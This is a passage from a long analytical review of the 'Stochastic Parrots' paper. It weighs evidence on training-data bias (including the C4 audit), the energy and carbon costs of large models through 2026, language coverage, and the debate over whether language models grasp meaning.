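Bender and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that in US and UK English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. The five premises don't establish this, because they concern who writes and which pages survive, and members of the same group hold different views. The most direct evidence in the paper is a count of GPT-2's training data, which included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit later banned. The count shows that such text was present, but testing the claim would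 require measuring how common these views are in a dataset and comparing the result with a survey of the public.

Bender still holds the stronger view. In slides for the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), she argues that developers who don't actively curate their data will end up with datasets that represent ideologies like white supremacy.

### Testing the premises on C4

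The dataset with the 400-word filter is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which Google researchers made from pages that Common Crawl collected in April 2019. Google used it to train Switch-C, the largest model that Bender and colleagues discuss. Soon after their paper appeared, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published an audit of C4's 365 million documents, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote both papers.

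The audit supports the premise about unequal access. In a random sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3 percent were on servers in the United States. Servers in Nigeria, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted about 27 of the pages, or 0.03 percent of the US number. Servers in India hosted 3.4 percent of the US number. Many Nigerian and Indian websites use servers abroad, so the true gaps must be smaller, but they are probably still large.

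The figures for Reddit and Wikipedia are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, so the survey of Reddit users describes the people who chose the pages, most of which other people wrote. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to pick web pages that resembled GPT-2's data, Wikipedia or books, and kept 570 gigabytes out of 45 terabytes of compressed text. The tastes of young American men therefore influenced a large part of the data, but only indirectly. Wikipedia supplied about 3 percent of GPT-3's training data. C4's developers didn't select pages in this way, and its largest source is Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents come from countries whose patent offices require a language other than English, so much of the English text of those patents is probably machine-translated.

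The evidence on moderation and crawling is thinner. The Twitter cases come from an ethnographic study, which can show that such suspensions happen but not how often. The claim about older bloggers is an inference from how crawlers work. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites supporting research, which found that crawlers' design led them to collect too many older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now run their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how these select pages.

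### What the word filter removed

Dodge and colleagues could test the filter directly because they also made a version of C4 without it. The filter removed 30 million documents, which made up about 8 percent of all documents but contained 21 percent of all tokens. The documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens and those it kept about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

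A computer analysis sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual, while others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents. In a small sample of these, 22 percent of the documents that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. The filter therefore removed legitimate writing about gay people, as Bender and colleagues had predicted, although most of the sample was the kind of text Google wanted to exclude.

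The differences between dialects were larger:

| Most likely dialect of the document | Share that the filter removed | Share of the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The filter still explains little of the shortage. These figures imply that African American English would have made up about 0.11 percent of the documents without the filter, compared with 0.07 percent with it. Most of the missing pages were lost earlier or never existed. The table is also a better guide to dialect than to who wrote the documents. The program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, and many Black Americans write standard English on websites, so their share of the authors must be far higher than 0.07 percent.

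Dodge and colleagues advised developers to stop using word lists, and some later datasets rely more on lists of web addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that blocks 4.6 million domains and also scores the words in each address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a list of about 3.7 million adult web addresses that schools normally use to restrict internet access. An address list won't exclude a medical page because of one word, but it can exclude everything on a misclassified site. The 2022 paper's list also covers some social networks.

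### Does the slant of the data reach the model?

Bender and colleagues cite several studies that trace a model's biases to its data. In one, BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction were overrepresented in texts about mental illness.

Dodge and colleagues looked for a similar match in C4. They put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a system built on a model pretrained on C4. Each question was about two people from different ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Jewish people were among the groups to which UnifiedQA's answers were most favourable, and Arab people were among those to which they were least favourable. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". This 7.5-point gap shrank to 4.5 points in *New York Times*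 articles and disappeared in Al Jazeera articles.

The researchers say they haven't shown causation. They also chose this pair of groups because UnifiedQA treated them so differently, and a match for one striking pair could be a coincidence. Training two otherwise identical models, one on each newspaper's kind of text, would be a much better test. Even a perfect match wouldn't mean that training data explains all of a model's bias, since models in the hiring game by Wu and colleagues formed stereotypes about groups that don't exist.

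Researchers have also used opinion polls to check whose views a model reflects. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to US survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had only been pretrained were closest to people who had lower incomes, held moderate views, or were Protestant or Catholic. Models trained on human feedback were closer to people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. The models reflected the opinions of people aged 65 and over particularly badly. That year Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used international polls and found that a model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries.

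These results fit the premises about age and rich countries. They fit less well with the idea that pretraining data favours the powerful within a country, because later training moved the models towards richer and better-educated Americans. However, the models are now old, and answers to multiple-choice questions can change with the layout.

### Do larger models have more bias?

The claim that size doesn't guarantee diversity doesn't imply that bias grows with size, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. The StereoSet results for the models of 2020 suggested that it does. RoBERTa, which Facebook trained on ten times as much text as BERT, also had a higher bias score than BERT on CrowS-Pairs, but the two models differ in other ways too. *BIG-bench*, a collection of more than 200 tests that hundreds of researchers published in 2022, found that social bias typically increased with scale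 when the context was ambiguous but could decrease when the context was narrow and clear.

The two sizes of Llama 3.1 showed a similar split on BBQ. The larger model guessed less often, but its guesses favoured the stereotype more strongly. A plausible explanation is that larger models learn the associations in their data more thoroughly and also get better at recognising when a question has an answer. Which effect matters more depends on the test.

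None of this isolates the effect of data, because developers usually increase parameters and text together and often change the post-training as well. To test whether web-scale data in particular makes models more biased, researchers would have to train models of the same design on samples of different sizes from the same source.

### Value lock

Even a representative dataset would go out of date. Bender and colleagues use the term "value lock" for the risk that technology built on old text entrenches older social views. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people, wrote the articles sooner, and updated articles about earlier cases as new ones appeared. A model trained before these changes would learn from the older coverage. Bender and colleagues add that models may learn little about movements that get little press,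 and may learn a distorted account of others, because news organisations often ignore peaceful protests and report violent ones.

How serious this is depends partly on how often developers retrain. In 2021 Bender and colleagues thought even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain fully often enough to keep up. That now looks too pessimistic. Companies release new models several times a year, though these aren't always newly pretrained, and many assistants can search the web. Web data is also fairly recent. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92 percent of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019, based on when the Internet Archive first recorded them.

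Old views can persist in recent text. The covert stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models resemble those that Americans reported in 1933, decades before the web existed. If people still write in ways that carry those associations, retraining models more often won't remove them.

There is also a disagreement about values that more frequent retraining cannot settle. Bender and colleagues describe the older views as "less-inclusive" and want models to keep up with social movements. Someone who opposes a movement would consider a model biased if it quickly adopted the movement's language. Bender and colleagues accept that such choices are political. They point out that women and men judge online sexual harassment differently, so any definition a developer builds into a system will match some people's views and conflict with others'.

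### Documentation debt

Developers who don't know what is in a dataset can't correct its slant. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" to describe having datasets that are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover thoroughly.

The effect of the proposal depends on what "thoroughly" means. If a person must check every document, the proposal rules out every large language model. At one minute per document and 2,000 hours a year, one person would need about 3,000 years to check C4. More practically, Dodge and colleagues recommend using programs and samples to report which websites the text comes from, what it contains and what the filters removed. They did all this for C4 after Google had finished it, so size alone doesn't make later documentation impossible.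 They did need access to the data, though. Google had published scripts for rebuilding C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars, and the developers of similar datasets hadn't released theirs at all. Dodge and colleagues also couldn't determine some facts, including who had written most of the text.

### The case against small, curated datasets

Training on less text makes models less capable. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that Transformers keep improving as developers add data and parameters. They were willing to give up some of this progress because they thought the push for larger models was diverting effort from better approaches. Given what models can do in 2026, that is a much bigger sacrifice than it seemed in 2021.

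According to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, models trained only on filtered web pages outperformed models trained on curated collections of sources that developers value for their quality, such as Wikipedia. This comparison doesn't test the kind of curation that Bender and colleagues want, which is meant to include people whom the web leaves out.

Large datasets can be documented. In 2025 a group led by the research organisation EleutherAI released the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 named sources. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size. This is good evidence that developers can know where their text comes from without losing much performance, at least at that scale. Knowing the sources doesn't make the text more diverse, since government documents and old books also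 have narrow ranges of authors.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that models pretrained without toxic pages wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. This is evidence against filtering more than against the argument of Bender and colleagues, who also object to this kind of filtering. A curator could include some hateful text and label it, although someone would still have to decide how much to include.

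The most important objection for today's assistants is that post-training can change behaviour learned from the data. The opinion polls suggest that it does, though human feedback did little to reduce GPT-3.5's covert bias. Bender and colleagues anticipated this objection, writing that further training might keep a model up to date but that somebody would still have to choose suitable data and check whether it had worked. OpenAI relied on about 40 people for InstructGPT. Post-training therefore lets a small group chosen by the company strongly influence views that came from millions of web authors, which could make a model fairer or just replace one slant with another.

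### What developers disclose in 2026

Governments now require some of the documentation that Bender and colleagues asked for, but companies have become less open overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which cover how companies acquire and process data and what the data contains. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed the least.

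Part of the fall comes from stricter indicators and the addition of secretive companies, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. But most of the companies in both editions lost points, including 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI, and some stopped publishing facts they used to disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all let people download their models, averaged only 30.

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the bill's 12 topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal or copyrighted material, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data. None covers languages, dialects or the people who wrote the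 text. A company could therefore comply fully without revealing the information needed to repeat the C4 audit.

Early summaries reveal very little. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories, such as public internet sources, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. Orr calls the early disclosures vague, and argues that even a complete list of contents wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't explain why developers included some sources and left out others. That criticism is fair, but knowing the contents is still useful. Dodge and colleagues found the problem with C4's filter by comparing two versions of the text, without any account of Google's reasons.

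xAI is trying to overturn the California law. It argues that the law compels speech and forces it to reveal trade secrets, and that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which can help people work out where a system's biases come from. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

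The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. Large developers have to list the top 10 percent of domain names by the amount of text scraped from them. This list is more useful than California's summary for checking whose writing a model has learned from, though it wouldn't show which pages a filter had removed.

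A fully open dataset allows much closer checks, but few prominent models come with one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. It also describes an exception, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, training code and data.

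## The argument about the cost of scale and who bears it

Larger models usually need more electricity and money as well as more text. In the third section of their paper, Bender and colleagues treat this as a question of fairness, asking who pays for large models and who gets something in return. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training large models emits a lot of carbon dioxide and costs a lot of money.
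2. Climate change harms the world's most marginalised communities first.
3. These communities benefit least from the models, which work in few languages and mostly serve people who are already well off.
4. The expense shuts many researchers out of the field.

Bender et al. conclude that researchers should report their energy use, judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy, and consider the environmental cost of very large models before anything else.

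Bender et al. ask whether it is fair for people in places such as the Maldives and Sudan to bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar models for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, or Sudanese Arabic. They say the Maldives will probably be underwater by 2100, and floods in Sudan affected 800,000 people in 2020.

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever produced it, so emissions from other countries' flights and steel production also harm Maldivians. The Maldives example supports a specific objection to language models only if the models' emissions are large enough to matter and the people harmed get little benefit from them.

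### The 284-tonne estimate

Bender and colleagues write that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). Bender and colleagues say the 2019 team trained this model, but the team was estimating emissions from an architecture search that Google's researchers had run, in which a program tries thousands of model designs and keeps the best ones.

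Strubell and colleagues took the number of training steps from Google's paper and calculated that the search would need 274,120 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. The machine would draw 1.515 kilowatts, and they multiplied by 1.58 to allow for cooling and other overheads:

1.515 × 274,120 × 1.58 ≈ 656,000 kilowatt-hours.

At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, this comes to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes.

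A month after the *Stochastic Parrots* paper appeared at FAccT, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) corrected the 2019 estimate of the search's emissions. The search had used a smaller model than the estimate assumed, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and had processed an eighth as much text per step. Correcting for both reduces the estimate 18.7-fold, to 15.2 tonnes. Google had also used its own, more efficient chips and a data centre with lower overheads. With those included, the search emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original estimate.

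Most of the researchers who wrote the correction worked for Google, including Jeff Dean, who had defended the company's treatment of Gebru. They had an interest in a low estimate, but they also included the people who ran the search. Outsiders can check the 18.7-fold correction from published details, while the rest depends partly on Google's internal measurements. Patterson and colleagues accept that the original mistake was easy to make, because the necessary details were scattered across Google's paper.

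The mistake doesn't affect the other figure that Bender and colleagues took from the 2019 paper, which is that raising BLEU, a score for translation quality, by 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. Strubell and colleagues based that figure on 32,623 hours of using Google's chips, almost exactly the number in the correction.

### What the correction changes

Patterson and colleagues also estimated the emissions from training several large models:

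| Model | Parameters (billions) | Electricity (megawatt-hours) | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 11 | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 619 | 24 | 4.3 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,500 | 179 | 59 |

Training GPT-3 emitted nearly twice as much as the mistaken estimate for the search, so the premise that training can emit hundreds of tonnes is still correct. But a model's size is a poor guide to its training emissions. Switch Transformer has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it emitted about a ninth as much, mainly because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

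The correction weakens the example more than the premise. GPT-3's 552 tonnes equal the annual emissions of about 110 average people, or one part in 60 million of the world's annual total. Training language models could not have made a noticeable difference to the Maldives in 2020. The environmental argument was stronger as a warning about growth. Bender and colleagues cited a 300,000-fold increase over six years in the computation used to train the largest models.

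### Electricity use in 2026

That warning has held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Running at full power, 1.9 gigawatts of capacity would use as much electricity in about 40 minutes as it took to train GPT-3.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up 17 percent in a year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Consumption by data centres that focus on AI rose 50 percent. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that all data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, with AI servers using about 175 of them, or 31 percent. Much of this electricity isn't for chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers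 together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double by 2035, to about 350 million tonnes, or 2 percent of emissions from electricity generation. AI's contribution is therefore no longer negligible, but other sources will still cause nearly all of the damage to the Maldives.

A single answer uses very little energy. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app in May 2025, about as much as nine seconds of television and 33 times less than a year earlier. The figure includes idle machines and cooling but excludes training. They also report emissions of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt, after accounting for the clean energy Google buys. The emissions figure would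 be nearly three times as high if it were based on the average emissions of the grids that supply Google's data centres.

Bahi collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same parts of the system:

| Task | Typical energy (watt-hours) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
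| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The figure for short answers is fairly reliable, since five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning and agent figures are less reliable, since nine of the ten reasoning estimates come from one modelling study and the agent figures come from two people's own usage logs. Still, agents almost certainly use far more energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports tests in which an agent handling one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per token as a server kept busy with many requests.

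A company's median prompt is a poor basis for estimating its total energy use, because a few demanding requests can use most of the energy. OpenAI reported a billion messages a day in December 2024. If each received a short answer, they would need about 14 megawatts at Bahi's typical figure. OpenAI had about 600 megawatts of capacity at the time. Research and training account for a large part of the difference. Longer tasks, spare capacity and less efficient answers probably explain much of the rest.

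Bender and colleagues proposed judging models on efficiency, which is sensible but won't limit emissions if demand grows faster than efficiency improves. Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet total consumption has kept rising because people use AI more and give it harder tasks.

Some costs fall closer to the data centres. The IEA warns that data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, although they can lower prices where there is spare capacity. In the United States, slow grid connections have led developers to start building their own gas-fired power plants. This weakens the reply by Patterson and colleagues that buying clean energy for data centres pays for new wind and solar power. Bender and colleagues also expected marginalised people in rich countries to suffer most from pollution, but national totals can't show whether data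 centres add to that inequality.

### Has inference overtaken training?

Bender and colleagues wrote that the cost of inference (running a finished model for its users) might greatly outweigh the cost of training in the long run. This was already a common view. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates by Nvidia and Amazon that inference made up 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work, though most of that work did not involve large language models.

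The split was much more even at the leading language model companies in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and development that year, after research and development took the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures that Epoch AI compiled from news reports. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of AI's energy use to inference, which may be true of AI as a whole but doesn't match the figures for these two companies.

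Strubell and colleagues had shown that experiments and failed attempts during development can use far more computing than the final training run. Training one of their models took 120 hours of processor time, but the whole project took 239,942 hours, about 2,000 times as much. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research computing costs at three companies. The prediction therefore held if "training" means only the run that produces the finished model, but it had not clearly come true by 2025 if the term covers all the work of developing the model.

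The split between training and inference affects which models save energy. Patterson and colleagues imagine a model that takes twice as much energy to train but 20 percent less to run. If training originally used 10 units and inference 90, the new total is 2 × 10 + 0.8 × 90, or 92 units, a saving of 8 percent. With an even split, the total would rise from 100 to 140. Training that uses a lot of energy can still save energy overall if developers use the large model to train a smaller one that many people use, as Google does with some versions of Gemini.

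Some of the same researchers argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted best practices. But at least at OpenAI, the power devoted to research and training must have grown, because half of the company's capacity at the end of 2025 was more than its entire capacity a year earlier.

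### Which languages benefit

Bender and colleagues noted in 2021 that over 90 percent of the world's languages, used by more than a billion people, had little or no support from language technology. Only 7 percent of GPT-3's training data was in languages other than English. Models trained on web text were therefore likely to work less well for groups that write little of it.

The best reply is that one large model can serve many languages. GShard translates 100 languages into English, and Patterson and colleagues report that it scored an average of 13.5 BLEU points higher than separate models for each language. Languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, gained more than languages like Spanish, because a shared model can apply what it learns from one language to another. If two billion people used GShard, its training emissions per person would be lower than the emissions from sending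 one text message. But GShard only translates into English, so it is weak evidence that a general assistant would work well in those languages.

Other research from the period had mixed results. Bender and colleagues cite a study in which multilingual BERT outperformed models trained on a comparable amount of text in a single language, for four languages with little data. Another review found that models designed for one language, or trained on more of its text, generally did better than the multilingual model. Multilingual training seems most useful for languages with little text, such as Dhivehi.

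Google added Dhivehi to its translation service in May 2022, which made one of the paper's two examples less stark. The claim that large models serve few languages is also out of date, because today's assistants can answer in many more languages than the models of 2021. But they still work better in some languages than in others. In OpenAI's own tests in 2025, GPT-5 scored about ten percentage points lower on exam questions in Yoruba than in Spanish. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, and results for smaller languages may well be worse.

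Speakers of some languages also pay more. Companies usually charge developers by the token, and models split text in less common languages into more tokens. In 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

### Who can afford to use and study large models

In 2021 Bender and colleagues cited smart speakers as an example of technology for the privileged, since owners needed money and an accent the device could understand. Chatbots are far more accessible. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and at typical US household prices, one dollar buys the electricity for roughly 17,000 short answers. Electricity is only part of the cost, but using so little per answer makes it easier to offer a free service. The economic gains may be less evenly spread. The IEA expects growth from AI to be concentrated in high-income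 countries, although poorer countries should benefit too.

The premise about research has held up best. Strubell and colleagues worried that universities couldn't compete when developing a single model cost $103,000 to $350,000 in rented computing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $100 million a day.

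Researchers can avoid much of this expense by studying models that companies let them download, such as Llama and Qwen, and many who study bias do so. But experiments on how pretraining data affects bias require training new models, which most researchers can afford only on a much smaller scale.

Strubell and colleagues proposed that governments fund shared computing centres for researchers. They calculated that buying the hardware for their own project would cost about $145,000 plus electricity, around half the price of renting it on demand. A Swiss consortium has since shown that this approach can work by training an open model on public supercomputers, though with far less computing power than the leading companies have.

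## The "stochastic parrot" claim about meaning and accountability

The title of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper comes from a passage in which Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) Their argument makes two claims. The first is that a model trained only on text has no access to what the text means. The second is that people read fluent text as somebody's message even when it isn't one, so biased text can do harm that no one is accountable for. The second claim matters more for social bias, though most of the public debate has been about whether models understand.

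### The octopus argument

The argument about meaning is older than the phrase. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. If E is the set of all expressions and I is the set of communicative intents (the things speakers want to get across or get done), then meaning is a set of pairs

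M ⊆ E × I,

where each pair (e, i) links an expression to an intent it can evoke. Understanding is the process of getting from e to i. An intent can concern a real window that someone should open, but also something abstract, such as a bank account.

Listeners get from an expression (e) to the speaker's intent (i) in two steps. They first work out the expression's "standing meaning", which is what it means in English whoever says it. They then use what they know about the speaker and the situation to infer the intent. A model that learns by predicting text is given only expressions, without their standing meanings or intents. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between expressions and intents, however much text it is trained on.

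They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often replied that way to similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

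In a second example, which doesn't require creativity, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub but not on any record of what they do when run. Bender and Koller argue that the model therefore couldn't predict a new program's output.

### Two sets of premises

The claims about meaning and accountability have no premises in common:

| Premise | Needed for the claim about meaning | Needed for the claim about accountability |
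|---|---|---|
| Meaning links language to something outside it | Yes | No |
| The model learned from text alone | Yes | No |
| Text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn the link | Yes | No |
| People read fluent text as somebody's message | No | Yes |
| Biased text can hurt readers or change how they treat a group | No | Yes |
| Nobody clearly answers for what the text says | No | Yes |

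In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains why people read a message into fluent text. Readers go beyond the words and ask what the author must have been trying to convey. This requires them to "imagine a mind behind the text", which they do by reflex even when a machine produced the text. Her main example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It used simple rules to turn a statement like "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room while she used it.

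Bender and colleagues argue that biased text does harm in several ways. If a model calls a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum", for example, women who read this may feel demeaned, and other readers may have a stereotype reinforced and act on it. The text can also end up in the training data of later models. Someone could do the same damage on purpose, for instance by filling an extremist message board with generated posts so that a new recruit thinks many people share their views.

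The effect on readers is plausible, but it is the least certain premise, because few studies have measured it.

### The "good morning" arrest

The paper's most concrete case involves machine translation. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. According to the newspaper *Haaretz*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police took the translation to be what the man had meant, and Bender and colleagues use the case to show how fluent output can hide an error.

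This case doesn't depend on whether the software understood Arabic. A bilingual person who misread the post could have caused the same arrest, but the police would have known whom to question about the mistake. A program that understands nothing would be much less dangerous if a publisher checked every sentence and took responsibility for it. The case is limited as evidence because it shows only that such harm can happen, not how often, and because it involves a translation error rather than a stereotype.

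Bender and colleagues blur the distinction between the two claims in a footnote. To distinguish communicative intent from mere control over a model's output, they suggest asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of that output. But accountability can change while the model stays the same. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and it didn't need to decide whether the chatbot understood anything.

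That ruling also shows that the premise about accountability is too strong if it means that nobody is ever responsible. In her 2026 article, Bender writes more carefully that software makes accountability "harder to trace (though no less present)". She cites four reasons that Helen Nissenbaum gave in 1996: many people contribute to a system, suppliers deny liability in software licences, users accept bugs as normal, and people tend to blame the computer. The first applies to the Workday lawsuit, in which the supplier says employers make the decisions and the plaintiffs want to hold the supplier liable. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bender describes M. C. Elish's research on "moral crumple zones", in which the worker closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, protecting the organisations that built and deployed it.

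### Does meaning require a link to the world?

Philosophers and psychologists have mostly disputed the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. People understand "postage stamp" because they know someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. They would recognise a stamp made of glass, or one that exists only online, although they have never seen either. People can also think about a perpetual motion machine, which can't exist.

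On this view, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter" and "payment" relate already has part of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped the text, just as the moon's movements can reveal gravity. They cite evidence that a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to each other.

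Piantadosi and Hill's examples of words without a physical referent don't refute Bender and Koller's definition, which allows intents about abstract and imaginary things. Piantadosi and Hill also accept that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut, so the two sides agree on much of what the octopus can do but disagree about whether to call it meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) similarly concludes that the argument is convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the octopus story is most forceful if only causal or informational contact with the world can connect a representation to it. If a matching structure can also do so, as the colour result suggests, text alone may provide part of that connection. *The Representational Alignment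 Hypothesis* (2026) makes this reply to the octopus argument, citing evidence that models trained on different kinds of data develop a common structure.

Another dispute is about the sentences a model produces rather than the model itself. *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* argues that words need the right kind of intentions behind them to have meaning, and that models lack these. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots may well lack such intentions but deny that sentences need them. Suppose a doctor points at a hospital room and says "She should receive her medication", unaware that two patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who medicates the patient in that room treats the wrong person but has still followed the instructions, because the sentence's public meaning differed from what the doctor had in mind.

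Stone and Stojnić have the better case, at least for the study of bias. They point out that critics rely on meaning whenever they call a chatbot's answer false, and the same is true when critics call it demeaning. Corvi and colleagues count a stereotype as harmful as soon as a system produces it, which makes sense only if the text means something before anyone reads it. This view is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say, since a sentence can have a meaning in English even if the program that wrote it had no intent. The dispute also matters less in practice than the papers' titles suggest. *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless* accepts that people can get true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output, so they can presumably get prejudices from it too.

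### A board inside a model

Bender and colleagues also wrote that a language model's text is not based on any "model of the world". Researchers can test this claim by examining a model's internals. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C4", with no rules or description of the board.

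The researchers then trained a second program to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the numbers inside the model. It was wrong for less than 2 percent of squares, compared with about a quarter when it read an untrained model. Since this might show only that the information was present, the researchers also tested whether the model used it. They changed the internal numbers to flip a disc on the hidden board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position.

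The experiment shows that predicting sequences can sometimes produce a model of what generated them. Othello is an easy case, though, because the moves completely determine the position, whereas English sentences leave most of the world undescribed. Bender and Koller could also reply that the Othello model does not connect E3 with a place on a board that someone could touch.

### Invented languages

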